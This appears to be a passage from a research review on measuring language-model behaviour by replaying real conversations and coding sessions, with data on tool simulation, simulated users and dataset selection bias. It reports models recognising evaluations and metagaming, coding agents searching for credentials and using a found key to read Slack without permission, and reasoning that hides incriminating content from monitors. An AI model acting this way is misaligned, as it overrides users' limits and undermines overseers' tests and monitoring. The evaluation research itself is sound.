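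The largest prefix error for any behaviour was a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the software they used to generate responses differed from the software that runs ChatGPT. They have since fixed this difference.

Old conversations were a fairly good substitute for new ones, at least between models this similar. A new feature that changed what people ask for could make the prefix error much larger. Using the latest conversations may help, because the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. This comparison is rough, since OpenAI also updated its system prompts during those weeks.

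An environment error matters less when both models go through the same replay. For harassment, the real rate with GPT-5.2 was 56.0 per 100,000 and the simulated rate with GPT-5.4 was 36.5, which suggests a fall of 35%. But the simulated rate with GPT-5.2 was only 37.6, so comparing the two simulated rates suggests a fall of just 3%. The real rate then rose by 13%, to 63.4. Both comparisons got the direction wrong, but the one between simulated rates was much closer. A researcher comparing two models should therefore replay both, even when the log already contains the older model's original responses. An error that affects one model more than the other can still distort the comparison.

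### Can models tell a replay from real use?

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. This is a particular problem when comparing models, because if model A recognises tests more often than model B and behaves better when it does, A will look better on test prompts even if the two behave identically in ordinary use.

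Real prompts contain fewer clues that the model is being tested. Williams and colleagues collected GPT-5.2's responses from real conversations, replays and traditional tests of alignment and ability. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 then read each full exchange and classified it as real use or a test. Another monitor checked for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model.

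| | Classified as a test | Metagaming in the chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replays | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Traditional tests | 98.9–100% | 0.8–76% |

The classifier relied mostly on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The 5.4% of real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Replays begin with messages from the same kind of traffic, so it makes sense that the classifier mistook about the same share of them for tests.

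These results show that a replay looks like real use to a reader of the whole exchange. They are weaker evidence of how GPT-5.2 interpreted the situation while responding, because a chain of thought may leave things out. Explicit remarks about being in an alignment test appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replays, compared with 27% in one group of traditional tests designed to detect scheming against developers.

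### Replaying work that uses tools

A chat response depends mostly on the conversation, which a log preserves, but an agent's work also depends on things outside the conversation. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls to read files, run programs, search the web or change a database, and each result affects what it does next. By the time of a replay, someone may have fixed the bug, moved the file or closed the account. The new model would then face a different task, even though the user's message is the same.

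Giving the new model access to the live systems is unsafe because an untested agent might delete data or leak a password, and the replay is supposed to reveal such behavior before release. Shadow deployment is also unsafe because two agents working on one request could both send the email or make the payment.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools. When the agent calls a tool, this *tool simulator* writes the result the call would probably have produced. They tested it on about 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent.

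A language model simulating tool results without other information has to invent the contents of files it has never seen, so the researchers gave the simulator several sources to draw on. It could read the original session and return the same result if the new model made the same call. It could run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time. It could also look up how the tools had responded in other sessions, and it had read-only access to network services.

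To test whether the results were realistic, the researchers showed a model judge the beginning of a session and two continuations, one real and one simulated, in random order, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The real runs came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated ones from GPT-5.5, so the judge could have used differences in the models' habits as well as mistakes in the simulated tools, but apparently it could do neither when the simulation had all the extra help.

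A better judge might still succeed, although the researchers spent eight rounds improving the instructions for both the simulator and the judge. For a comparison, it matters more that a replay gives the right rates of behaviour. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions with simulated tools, its rates of misalignment were "just about" within the error bars of the real rates.

The original session is less helpful when the new model takes a different approach, because the session has no record of what the tools would have returned. The simulation is therefore likely to be least reliable on tasks where the two models' approaches differ most.

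### Two models on the same coding tasks

OpenAI has since used the method to compare GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 for its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model. Researchers ran both models from the same points in employees' coding sessions, so changes in usage don't affect the results as they would in a comparison of the two models' logs. GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned in several categories, but nearly all the flagged cases were minor, and the rate of serious ones was 0.01% for both models. GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, and took action when the user had only asked a question.

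OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar comparison between Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 coding tasks. Each model ran with its own system prompt, so the results reflect the models as OpenAI runs them. A monitor rated misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4, where level 3 is behaviour a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one level 3 case, an employee asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages, although nothing in the conversation gave it permission.

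| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a flag at level 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks with a flag at level 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Evaluation awareness in the chain of thought | 2.8% | 9.6% |

Astra received 53% fewer serious flags. If the tasks are independent, the difference of 39 is about 3.8 standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

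The last row is a reason for caution. Astra showed evaluation awareness in the replays more than twelve times as often as the several models in the original sessions did (0.76%). Real prompts alone evidently don't keep a model from suspecting a test. The simulated tools may have been part of the reason, since Astra's simulated runs passed for real ones only 42.6% of the time. Astra may also be more likely than earlier models to suspect a test, even in real use. Replaying Astra's own later sessions through Astra would help separate these explanations.

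To check whether this awareness could explain the result, OpenAI left out tasks where either model's reasoning mentioned a possible test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is some evidence against that explanation, but the check can't exclude tasks where a model suspected a test without writing it down.

The monitor has a similar weakness because it judged misalignment from the chain of thought. In the same report, OpenAI states that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so some of the fall in flags could come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed. Identical prompts don't prevent this, since the monitor works better on one model than on the other. A fairer check would have people judge both models' actions on a sample of the same tasks without seeing the reasoning, although that would miss some kinds of deception.

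Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords and keys. Less revealing reasoning can't explain that increase.

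## What changes after the first message of a conversation?

After the first message, what a user writes depends partly on the model's replies. Suppose a woman writes that she lent her sister $400, hasn't been paid back, and wonders whether to bring it up at dinner on Sunday. Model A replies that this sounds awkward and asks whether they are close. She answers that they used to be, but have barely talked since their father died. Model B would have drafted a polite text to the sister, and the woman would have asked for a shorter version.

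Model A now has to respond to a message about grief, while Model B would have had to respond to an editing request. A's second response will probably be warmer, even if both models would handle either message the same way, because user demand now depends on the model.

The prompt for the second response also contains the first response. Suppose model A responded to the first message with a question. If a researcher takes that conversation from A's logs and has model B write the next response, B has to continue from A's question.

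### How users adapt to a model

The best measurement of how much users adapt comes from image generation. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 1,893 people to versions of OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and its more capable successor, DALL-E 3. Each person had at least ten attempts to reproduce a target image. The models kept no memory of earlier attempts, so only the people could adapt.

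People using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts 24% longer on average than DALL-E 2 users did, and the gap widened over successive attempts. Their images were also closer to the target, by 0.0164 on a similarity scale. The researchers then ran the prompts through both models. The DALL-E 2 users' prompts scored 0.0084 higher on DALL-E 3, about half of the total gain. The other half came from the different prompts people wrote when using DALL-E 3.

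As in the warmth example, this split depends on which prompts the comparison starts from. On DALL-E 2, the prompts written for DALL-E 3 scored only 0.0020 higher than the others, a difference that could easily be chance. That leaves 0.0144, or 88% of the gain, attributable to the model. The extra detail apparently did little for DALL-E 2, which couldn't follow it. Replaying only the old model's prompts would have predicted half the improvement people got.

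Chat users also react to what a model writes. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined WildChat responses that clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. Among users who wrote again, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement.

Suppose model A challenges such positions 30% of the time and model B 10%, and both endorse them otherwise. At Huang's rates, users would push back against model A in 11.9% of cases and model B in 9.4%, so A's logs would contain more arguments even if both models started with the same users. These rates are observational, though, so the people whose positions the assistant challenged may have been more argumentative to begin with.

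### Another model's words in the history

*Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when one model takes over a conversation from another. One model wrote every response except the last, which a second model wrote. In the baseline, the second model wrote every response. The researchers tried all 72 ordered pairs of nine models on 200 conversations from each of two tests.

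In the test where instructions accumulate over three turns, the switch changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 points. The change was statistically significant for 18 pairs, compared with about four expected by chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better after every other model's responses, by 6.6 points on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse after all of them, by 2.4 points. Comparing these two models on other models' conversations would therefore favour Gemini by about 9 points more than comparing each on its own conversations. Part of this difference arises because the score also reflects how well the earlier model's first responses followed the instructions.

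The effect can be larger in long tasks. In *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna started coding tasks and the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol finished them. Sol solved 67.5% of the tasks when it received Luna's full history and 79.7% when it received only the files as Luna had left them. The files were the same in both conditions, so the history itself lowered Sol's solve rate by about 12 points. When Sol started and Luna finished, Sol's history helped Luna, which solved 81.0% with it and 75.4% without it.

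Models seem to pick up habits from the conversation history. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, found that on shopping tasks Qwen3.5-27B normally mentions budgets and checks its work more often than the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. When it continued from the smaller model's history, it did both almost as rarely as the smaller model. Such imitation makes models look more alike in a replay than they are in their own conversations. Summarising the history reduced the imitation but also removed some useful information.

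Another option is to blank out the earlier responses. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026, *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*) replaced all of them with "Acknowledged" in 2,973 conversations and had the same model write the final response again. Scores rose slightly, by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Blanking keeps the earlier responses from favoring either of the two models being compared, but the resulting conversations are unlike anything in ordinary use.

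### Models that can leave a conversation

These studies mostly measured success at tasks. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) studied how often models would leave a conversation, or "bail", if they had the option, and found that another model's transcript can also distort a measurement of behaviour.

They tested three open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-2B and GLM-4-32B, on real conversations from WildChat and ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. At each user message, the tested model received the whole conversation so far, including the original model's responses, and continued it. The researchers offered the exit in three ways:

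| Exit | How the model leaves | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Calls a tool for switching to a new conversation | Works only with models trained to use tools |
| String | Writes the word SWITCHCONVERSATION | Hard to hide from the user |
| Question | Chooses to leave when a temporary message asks after each response | Costs more, and the order of the options affects the choice |

All three told the model that its choice would not affect the current conversation.

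The models left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model, the type of exit and the dataset. A conversation counted if the model left at any point, so longer conversations gave it more chances to leave. A model with a 1% chance of leaving at each message would leave 9.6% of ten-message conversations.

To test how much the borrowed transcripts mattered, Ensign and colleagues used BailBench, 1,630 single-message prompts that represent situations in which models leave. DeepSeek R1 wrote the prompts, and the researchers selected and edited them. They asked each model whether it wanted to leave, either after its own response or after one by GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4. The borrowed responses raised the rate of leaving, in some cases so much that the researchers think their real-world estimates could be up to four times too high.

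The researchers have no good explanation for this. Imitation doesn't fully account for it, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 left much less often themselves. GPT-4 mostly gave the same one-line refusal, and other models often left after reading it, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses were fairly varied and had a similar effect.

The question method also produced false positives. Qwen favoured leaving in 8,319 WildChat cases, but in 1,852 of them (22%) it had misread the question. For example, when the user had been asking for translations, Qwen treated the question as the next text to translate, and when Qwen had asked the user for a missing document, it treated the question as that document.

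Allowing for both problems, Ensign and colleagues estimate that the real rates are between 0.06% and 7%. Dividing the original figures by four and removing 22% gives nearly the same range, 0.055% to 6.2%. This correction is rough because the false positives affect only the question method, and fourfold is the largest inflation the researchers found, not a typical one. They also measured the inflation on single-message prompts, about 90% of which were harmful requests, so it could be quite different on ordinary WildChat conversations.

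The inflation varied between models, so it could change their order as well as their rates. Suppose A leaves 8% of borrowed conversations and B leaves 4%, and the borrowed text quadruples A's rate but doesn't affect B's. In their own conversations, A would leave 2% and B 4%.

The type of exit also affected which prompts a model left, while changes to the wording mostly affected how often it left. Moving the question into the system prompt produced another pattern, which Ensign and colleagues could not explain either. A ranking of models by how often they leave therefore applies only to the exit used.

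A model can refuse a request and still continue the conversation, but leaving ends it, and a model may leave even if it was willing to comply. Ensign and colleagues estimate that models left without refusing in 0–13% of the real conversations. For the tool and the string, they multiplied the chance of leaving by the chance of not refusing, which assumes that leaving and refusing are unrelated for a given prompt. If a model refused half the time and left on exactly those occasions, this method would give 25% when the true figure was zero.

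Their experiments with refusals are better evidence. *Jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, tended to raise the rate of leaving. In two Qwen models, the estimated rate of leaving without refusing on BailBench rose from 0–2% to as much as 34%. Modifying Qwen3-8B to suppress refusals raised this rate from 3% to as much as 31%, but only with some types of exit. The researchers also found prompts that a model refuses without leaving, such as a request to help hide evidence of a bomb in a crowded building. They think the model stays because it might still talk the user out of the plan.

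### Four ways to compare longer conversations

Researchers can compare models beyond a single response in several ways, which differ in what they measure and what they cost.

| Design | What it measures | Main weakness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First messages only | How the models respond to identical openings | Misses everything later | One response per model |
| One regenerated turn | How the models continue the same history | The history contains one model's words | One response per model, with more text to read |
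| Branches with a simulated user | How whole conversations differ with that simulator | The simulator may not react as people do | Many responses, plus the simulated messages |
| Random assignment of conversations | How whole conversations differ with real users | No pairing, and hard to say what caused a difference | Many real users, some of whom get an untested model |

With *first messages only*, both models respond to the woman's question about the loan. The researcher can compare A's question about the sister with B's draft text without either model's earlier replies affecting the result. But the opening message doesn't mention the father's death, so the researcher can't see how either model would respond to it.

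With *one regenerated turn*, B receives the opening message, A's question and the woman's answer, then writes the next response, which will probably offer condolences. This shows how B handles grief after A has brought it up, but B's own conversations may rarely reach that subject. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) used this design to run the same participants' messages and histories through four assistant models, because fully simulated conversations had differed from the human ones. OpenAI's replays also regenerate one turn, and using histories from other models changed its estimates by a factor of up to about 2.5.

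If we keep all of the woman's recorded messages and let B write every response, B drafts a text to the sister, but the woman's next message answers a question that isn't in B's response. Li and colleagues also replay recorded user messages when they edit a single earlier response, and they state that their results exclude any later adaptation by the user.

*Branches with a simulated user* avoid this mismatch, but the later messages no longer come from the woman. Both models start from the loan question, and another model plays the woman, replying to each response. When A asks whether the sisters are close, the simulator has to make up an answer, and it may never mention a death in the family. In B's branch, it may simply thank B for the draft.

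With *random assignment*, as in an A/B test, each user talks to only one model, so nobody finds out what that user would have written to the other. Across thousands of users, the difference between the two groups' conversations reflects the models' own tendencies, the users' adaptation and the effect of each model's earlier responses.

*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* points out that this design randomises the choice of model but not the conversation that follows. A researcher therefore can't fairly compare A with B on only the conversations that turned to grief. A gets people talking about their families by asking, while in conversations with B, a death comes up only if the user raises it, so the two groups of users may be very different.

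### How faithful are simulated users?

Simulated users are much cheaper than real ones, and *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that they can be an effective substitute. Later studies are more critical.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played customers in 165 airline and retail tasks. On a 100-point index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The simulators were too cooperative and gave too much information at the start, which made the agent's job easier. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing users.

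Results also depend on which model simulates the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept the agent fixed and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Simulated results differed from results with real people by an average of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

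Some of these errors cancel in a comparison of models. If a simulated user is equally overpolite to A and B, the measured difference between them may still be about right. A simulator that doesn't react to what the models do differently is a more serious problem. In Huang's study, a simulator based on GPT-6 Luna pushed back at the same rate, 27.1%, after challenges and after endorsements. In the earlier example, where A challenges users more often than B, this simulator would miss the 2.5-point difference in pushback that real users would show.

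Luna responded more than real users did to whether the assistant seemed to be right. After a challenge, it pushed back 21% of the time if a model judge considered the assistant's position correct and 49% if not, compared with 19% and 24% for real users. It sometimes argued against the position it was supposed to hold. Another GPT simulator and two based on Claude reacted to challenges more as people do, although all three pushed back too often overall. Researchers should check how a simulator reacts to the specific behaviour they want to compare.

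### Combining random assignment with replay

Jahani and colleagues combined random assignment with replay, and the same approach would work for chat. Suppose a service assigns new users to A or B at random. A researcher then takes each conversation up to the user's second message, has both models write the next response, and counts how many sound warm:

| | Histories from A's conversations | Histories from B's conversations |
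|---|---|---|
| A responds | 40% | 30% |
| B responds | 34% | 22% |

Users would see warm second responses 40% of the time from A and 22% from B, a gap of 18 points. When both models respond to identical histories, the gap is only 6 or 8 points. The other 12 or 10 points arise because the two models' conversations went in different directions after the first response.

That part still combines the effects of the users' messages and the models' own earlier responses. Blanking out the first response in both sets of histories, as Li and colleagues do, would give a rough idea of which matters more. If A's histories still drew warmer responses than B's, the users' messages would be the more likely cause.

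## Which prompts are missing, and when does that distort the result?

A riddle is much more likely to appear in a public comparison of models than a hospital manager's request for help wording a written warning to a nurse. The manager would have to visit a site that collects prompts, type the request there and agree to its release. The site's privacy software would have to let the request through even though it names the nurse. On a pairwise arena, the manager would also have to vote, and the site's operators would have to publish the data.

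If a user never submits a request, the mix of prompts changes, but the measured difference between two models on each remaining prompt is still correct. The average difference describes the collected prompts and may not apply to others. If a user reads two responses before deciding whether to vote, the responses affect which pairs researchers see, and this can bias the comparison itself.

Let k be the chance that a prompt and its two responses end up in the data. If k depends only on the prompt x, the result is an average of the true differences d(x), weighted by p(x) · k(x) instead of p(x). If k also depends on what the models wrote, the observed difference on x generally no longer equals d(x), and collecting more data of the same kind won't correct the error.

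| Filter | What it tends to remove | Do the responses affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the site | Requests from people who don't try out AI tools | Not directly |
| Willingness to submit | Confidential work | No |
| Consent | Private matters | Only if users decide afterwards |
| Removal | Personal details, sexual or violent content | Yes, if the check includes responses |
| Voting | Probably pairs that look alike | Yes |
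| Publication | Repeated prompts | Usually not |

### Who uses the site

Arena's users are disproportionately developers, according to Singh and colleagues, which may explain why so many prompts are puzzles and maths problems. In one released sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 English words, so users could not paste in a long contract.

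WildChat, the public collection of logs behind many of the studies described so far, drew different users. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, gathered the logs by hosting free chatbots on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The chatbots ran on OpenAI's models, and users agreed to the release of their conversations in exchange for free access. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that they needed no account and avoided the usual rate limits. That may have attracted people with little money, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people who wanted to test how far a model would go with explicit requests. Nobody knows the proportions, because the users are anonymous.

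In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat with conversations from a sample of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a mainstream assistant. They labeled both sets by subject with the same model. Light users were active on 1 to 10 days, and heavy users on 26 or more.

| Share of conversations | Copilot, light users | Copilot, heavy users | WildChat, light users |
|---|---|---|---|
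| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

WildChat's light users asked about programming more often than Copilot's heaviest users did. Some of those light users are probably heavy users, since someone whose internet address changes appears in WildChat as several people. That problem doesn't affect WildChat's overall mix of subjects, which is also closest to that of Copilot's heavy users.

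The gap between WildChat and ordinary ChatGPT use looks just as large. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) labelled 37,845 Australian WildChat conversations and found that 61.1% were work-related, compared with 37.3% in OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT worldwide. Users wanted the model to produce something, such as a translation or code, in 74.8% of the conversations, compared with 39.8% worldwide.

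They suggest that Australians may use ChatGPT in a distinctive way, but warn that the samples aren't comparable. Their figures for other countries make WildChat the likelier explanation. The work share was 53.0% for Canada, 51.0% for the United States, 40.9% for the United Kingdom and 83.8% for China. Like Australia's, these shares are all above the worldwide figure, which Australian habits wouldn't explain.

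The worldwide figure also has gaps. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that individuals manage, leaving out company accounts and the coding agent Codex. OpenAI says the data therefore probably under-represents business and technical use. Whether a set of prompts appears to resemble real use thus depends on which part of real use the comparison data covers.

### What people hold back

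Visitors to an arena also choose which of their questions to ask there. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes an arena that the French government opened to the public in October 2024. The arena may publish any prompt, so users are often reluctant to submit confidential or work-related requests. The data contain few prompts about law, healthcare, internal administration or company decisions. Science, technology and education together make up 32% of the topic labels, perhaps because schools and universities use the site a lot.

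Many people also come to an arena to test the models, which Termignon and colleagues think leads to shorter, simpler prompts. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) similarly reports more edge cases and ill-defined tasks in LMSYS-Chat-1M, collected in Arena's early days, than in WildChat. Prompts also depend on the product. In *Search Arena* (2025), where the models can search the web, the average prompt is less than a tenth as long as in WildChat, because people mostly ask short factual questions.

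Comparisons between sites mix the effects of the users and the setting, but one dataset from a single site separates them a little better. *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) contains 200,000 direct chats with one model and 30,000 battles, all collected from Arena's site and all about images. The direct chats contained more coding, homework and diagrams, and the battles more captions, jokes and creative writing. Direct-chat prompts were also about twice as long, at 184 tokens against 90.

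Chou and colleagues suspect that people use direct chat to get free help from expensive models with their daily tasks. If so, the website collects paired responses only for prompts people write for fun, while their work prompts go to direct chat. There would then be reason to doubt that a preference for model A's jokes about a cat picture over model B's carries over to chemistry homework, even if the preference itself is sound.

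### Consent and removal

The timing of consent matters. WildChat's users consented before they saw any response, while people chose to make the conversations in *ShareChat* (2025) public afterwards, presumably often because they liked, or were amused by, what a model wrote. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes a release with 129,584 of these shared conversations, including 94,086 with ChatGPT and only 911 with Claude.

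Suppose a model is funny in 2% of its responses, and users share 5% of the funny ones and 0.1% of the rest. Then about 51% of the shared responses will be funny. If another model's users share funny responses less often, that model will look much less funny in the shared data even if it is just as funny.

Having both models respond afresh to the shared prompts avoids comparing a hand-picked response with an ordinary one. Some selection remains, because the prompts are still the ones on which the original model tended to be funny. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which come from earlier models' failures, have the same drawback. Suppose model A has a 10% chance of misbehaving on each of 1,000 prompts and never misbehaves otherwise, and model B does the same on a different 1,000. A researcher collects the 100 or so prompts on which A misbehaved and runs both models again. A will misbehave on about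 ten of them and B on none, although they are equally bad overall. To compare them fairly, the researcher would need to collect the prompts on which B misbehaved in the same way, or not select on failures at all.

After consent, the French arena's software checks every conversation for personal or sensitive information and drops the whole conversation, with its votes, if it finds any. This removes about 5% of conversations, very likely including the one about the nurse. The check covers entire conversations, so a model that often repeats names or makes up telephone numbers could lose more of its responses than a model that doesn't. The published data would then show slightly less of this behaviour than occurred on the site.

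Rules for unsafe content can differ between models. In VisionArena's direct chats, the site automatically checked the text of prompts only for proprietary models, to comply with their owners' policies. The open models' logs therefore contain kinds of unsafe requests that the site screened out for proprietary ones. A researcher who compared refusals in these chats would find more prompts that a model might refuse in the open models' logs. The battles don't have this problem, because the site checked all of their prompts.

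Researchers then apply their own filters. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) left out WildChat conversations that ended in an immediate refusal, along with those tagged as adversarial, explicit or impossible to classify. These exclusions make sense for a study of how longer exchanges go wrong, and most of the refusals followed invalid input anyway. But the remaining prompts would be a skewed sample for comparing refusals, because they include only requests that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 didn't immediately refuse. They could still reveal that another model is stricter, but not that it accepts requests the older models turned down, since those requests have been removed.

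### When users decide whether to vote

By February 2026, the French arena had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes on whole conversations. Because some conversations contain several prompts, these totals don't show what share of conversations ended without a vote, but it is probably large. Users have little reason to choose between two nearly identical responses and are more likely to vote when the difference is striking.

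Suppose two models respond to 1,000 prompts and their responses differ noticeably on 200. Users vote on 60% of the pairs that differ and 20% of the rest:

| | Pairs | Chance of a vote | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses differ | 200 | 60% | 120 |
| Responses are alike | 800 | 20% | 160 |
| Total | 1,000 | 28% | 280 |

The models differ on 20% of the prompts, but those prompts account for 43% of the votes (120 of 280). Anyone who studies only the battles with votes will think the models differ about twice as often as they do.

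The difference can also change direction. Suppose the behaviour is warmth. Of the 200 pairs that differ, only A is warm in 120 and only B is warm in 80, so A is 4 points warmer over all 1,000 prompts. If users vote on 60% of each kind of pair, the votes include 72 pairs where only A is warm and 48 where only B is, and A looks 8.6 points warmer. If they instead vote on 40% of the pairs where only A is warm and 90% of those where only B is, the counts swap and B looks 8.6 points warmer. In both cases users vote on 120 of the 200 pairs that differ, and the table would be the same.

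These voting rates are invented, and we don't know how strongly real voting depends on the responses. The French data could help answer this, because Termignon and colleagues publish the conversations and the votes as separate datasets. A researcher could check whether the two responses differ more in pairs that received a vote than in pairs that didn't.

For behaviours that a judge can identify from the text, the simplest remedy is to ignore the votes and score every pair. Measuring which response users prefer requires votes, so the researcher has to correct for the missing ones. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026) addresses a general version of this problem, in which people's observed choices over-represent the items they happened to come across. It uses inverse-probability weighting, the same method that corrects for a router's choices. In the example, weighting the 120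 votes by 1/0.6 and the 160 votes by 1/0.2 recovers the original 200 and 800 pairs. A router can record its probabilities, but the researcher has to use the logs, including battles without votes, to estimate the chance that a user votes. If some unrecorded feature of the responses affects voting, the correction will be incomplete.

Discarding some of the votes also changes the mix of prompts. In VisionArena, users rated both responses as bad in 31% of battles about homework and 11% of those about captions. If a researcher started with equal numbers of each and dropped the battles where both responses were rated bad, homework's share would fall from 50% to 44%, and the remaining homework problems would be the easier ones for these models.

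Exclusions are sometimes necessary. The arena described in *CoArena* (2026), which compares agents that operate computers, drops a battle if, for example, the text named a model, an outage left one side without a result, or the two sides had different step limits. It also ignores votes that people cast too quickly to have read both results. Most of these rules have little to do with how well a model behaved. The rule against battles in which the user stopped one side early is more worrying, because people may well stop an agent when it is performing badly. The arena publishes a count for every reason, so readers can at least check whether such cases are common enough to matter.

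### Repeats and changes over time

Published data can also leave out repeated prompts that were in the original traffic. Singh and colleagues looked at 197,217 single-turn conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing exact and near-duplicate prompts cut the total by 20% on average and by 26.5% in March. In January, 7.3% of the December prompts appeared again word for word. The datasets that Arena releases have already been deduplicated, so the researchers needed raw traffic to see the repetition.

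Whether to remove repeated prompts depends on what the report is trying to measure. If thousands of people really ask models to count the r's in "strawberry", an average over Arena's traffic should include all of those requests. An average over distinct prompts gives that prompt the same weight as one that a single person asked once. Both averages are valid, but they can differ, so a report should state which one it gives.

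Repeated prompts from one person can distort a result even when they are a small share of the sample. Among the WildChat conversations that models chose to leave, Ensign and colleagues found 728 about fish dying from farts, and they think a single user probably wrote them all. These make up less than 1% of the roughly 100,000 conversations tested, which were about a quarter of WildChat's English conversations. But if all 728 are among the 8,319 cases in which Qwen favoured leaving, that user accounts for about 9% of those cases. Results about rare behaviours are especially easy to distort this way, because a few hundred odd prompts can be a large part of the total. Counting each user once, or leaving each heavy user out in turn to see whether the result changes, would expose the problem.

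The mix of prompts also changes over time. On Arena, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Chinese jumped to 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese ranking, and had fallen back to 6.2% by January 2025.

Drift in the prompts can distort a ranking that combines battles from different periods, but not a comparison in which two models respond to the same prompts at the same time. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues with four models and two kinds of task, model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind and 20% on the second, so B would win 55% of the time with equal numbers of both. When D was retired before the second kind became common, most of its battles were on the first kind, where it usually lost to B, and the ranking of the four models changed.

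WildChat has changed even more abruptly. Conversations in which people chat or talk about themselves were generally below 10% of the Australian subset until late 2024, but reached 34% in January 2025 and 60% in June. This increase may be weak evidence of how Australians use chatbots. Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes in the later WildChat data, caused by many prompts built from identical templates for jobs such as translation. These prompts appear to be automated, so they used only conversations from before September 2024. A random sample of the full dataset would include many of these prompts.

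A growing share of Claude sessions are long tasks that the model carries out as an agent, so "chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people are using AI", according to Anthropic's June 2026 report. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of messages in Anthropic's chat and office products, while the median session that produced one in Claude Code, its coding agent, had a single human prompt. Even a recent collection of chats would miss these agent sessions. The mix of requests also changes with the season. On April 14, the day before the American filing deadline, requests about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

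### Testing WildChat against real ChatGPT traffic

OpenAI can test whether WildChat reveals anything about models in current use despite these differences, because it has both the public prompts and the private traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 through five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, and used a model judge to look for 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour. They compared the rates with each model's rates in real ChatGPT conversations, estimated from at least about 200,000 conversations per model.

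The most relevant result for comparing models is how closely their ranking on WildChat matched their ranking in real use. Sheahan and Carroll ranked five models on each behaviour, once by their rates in real use and once by their rates on WildChat. Over 18 behaviours, the mean rank correlation was 0.57, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. For example, swapping the first and third of five models gives a correlation of 0.6 and leaves 7 of the 10 pairs in the right order. In a companion study of three of the models, Williams and colleagues found that WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time.

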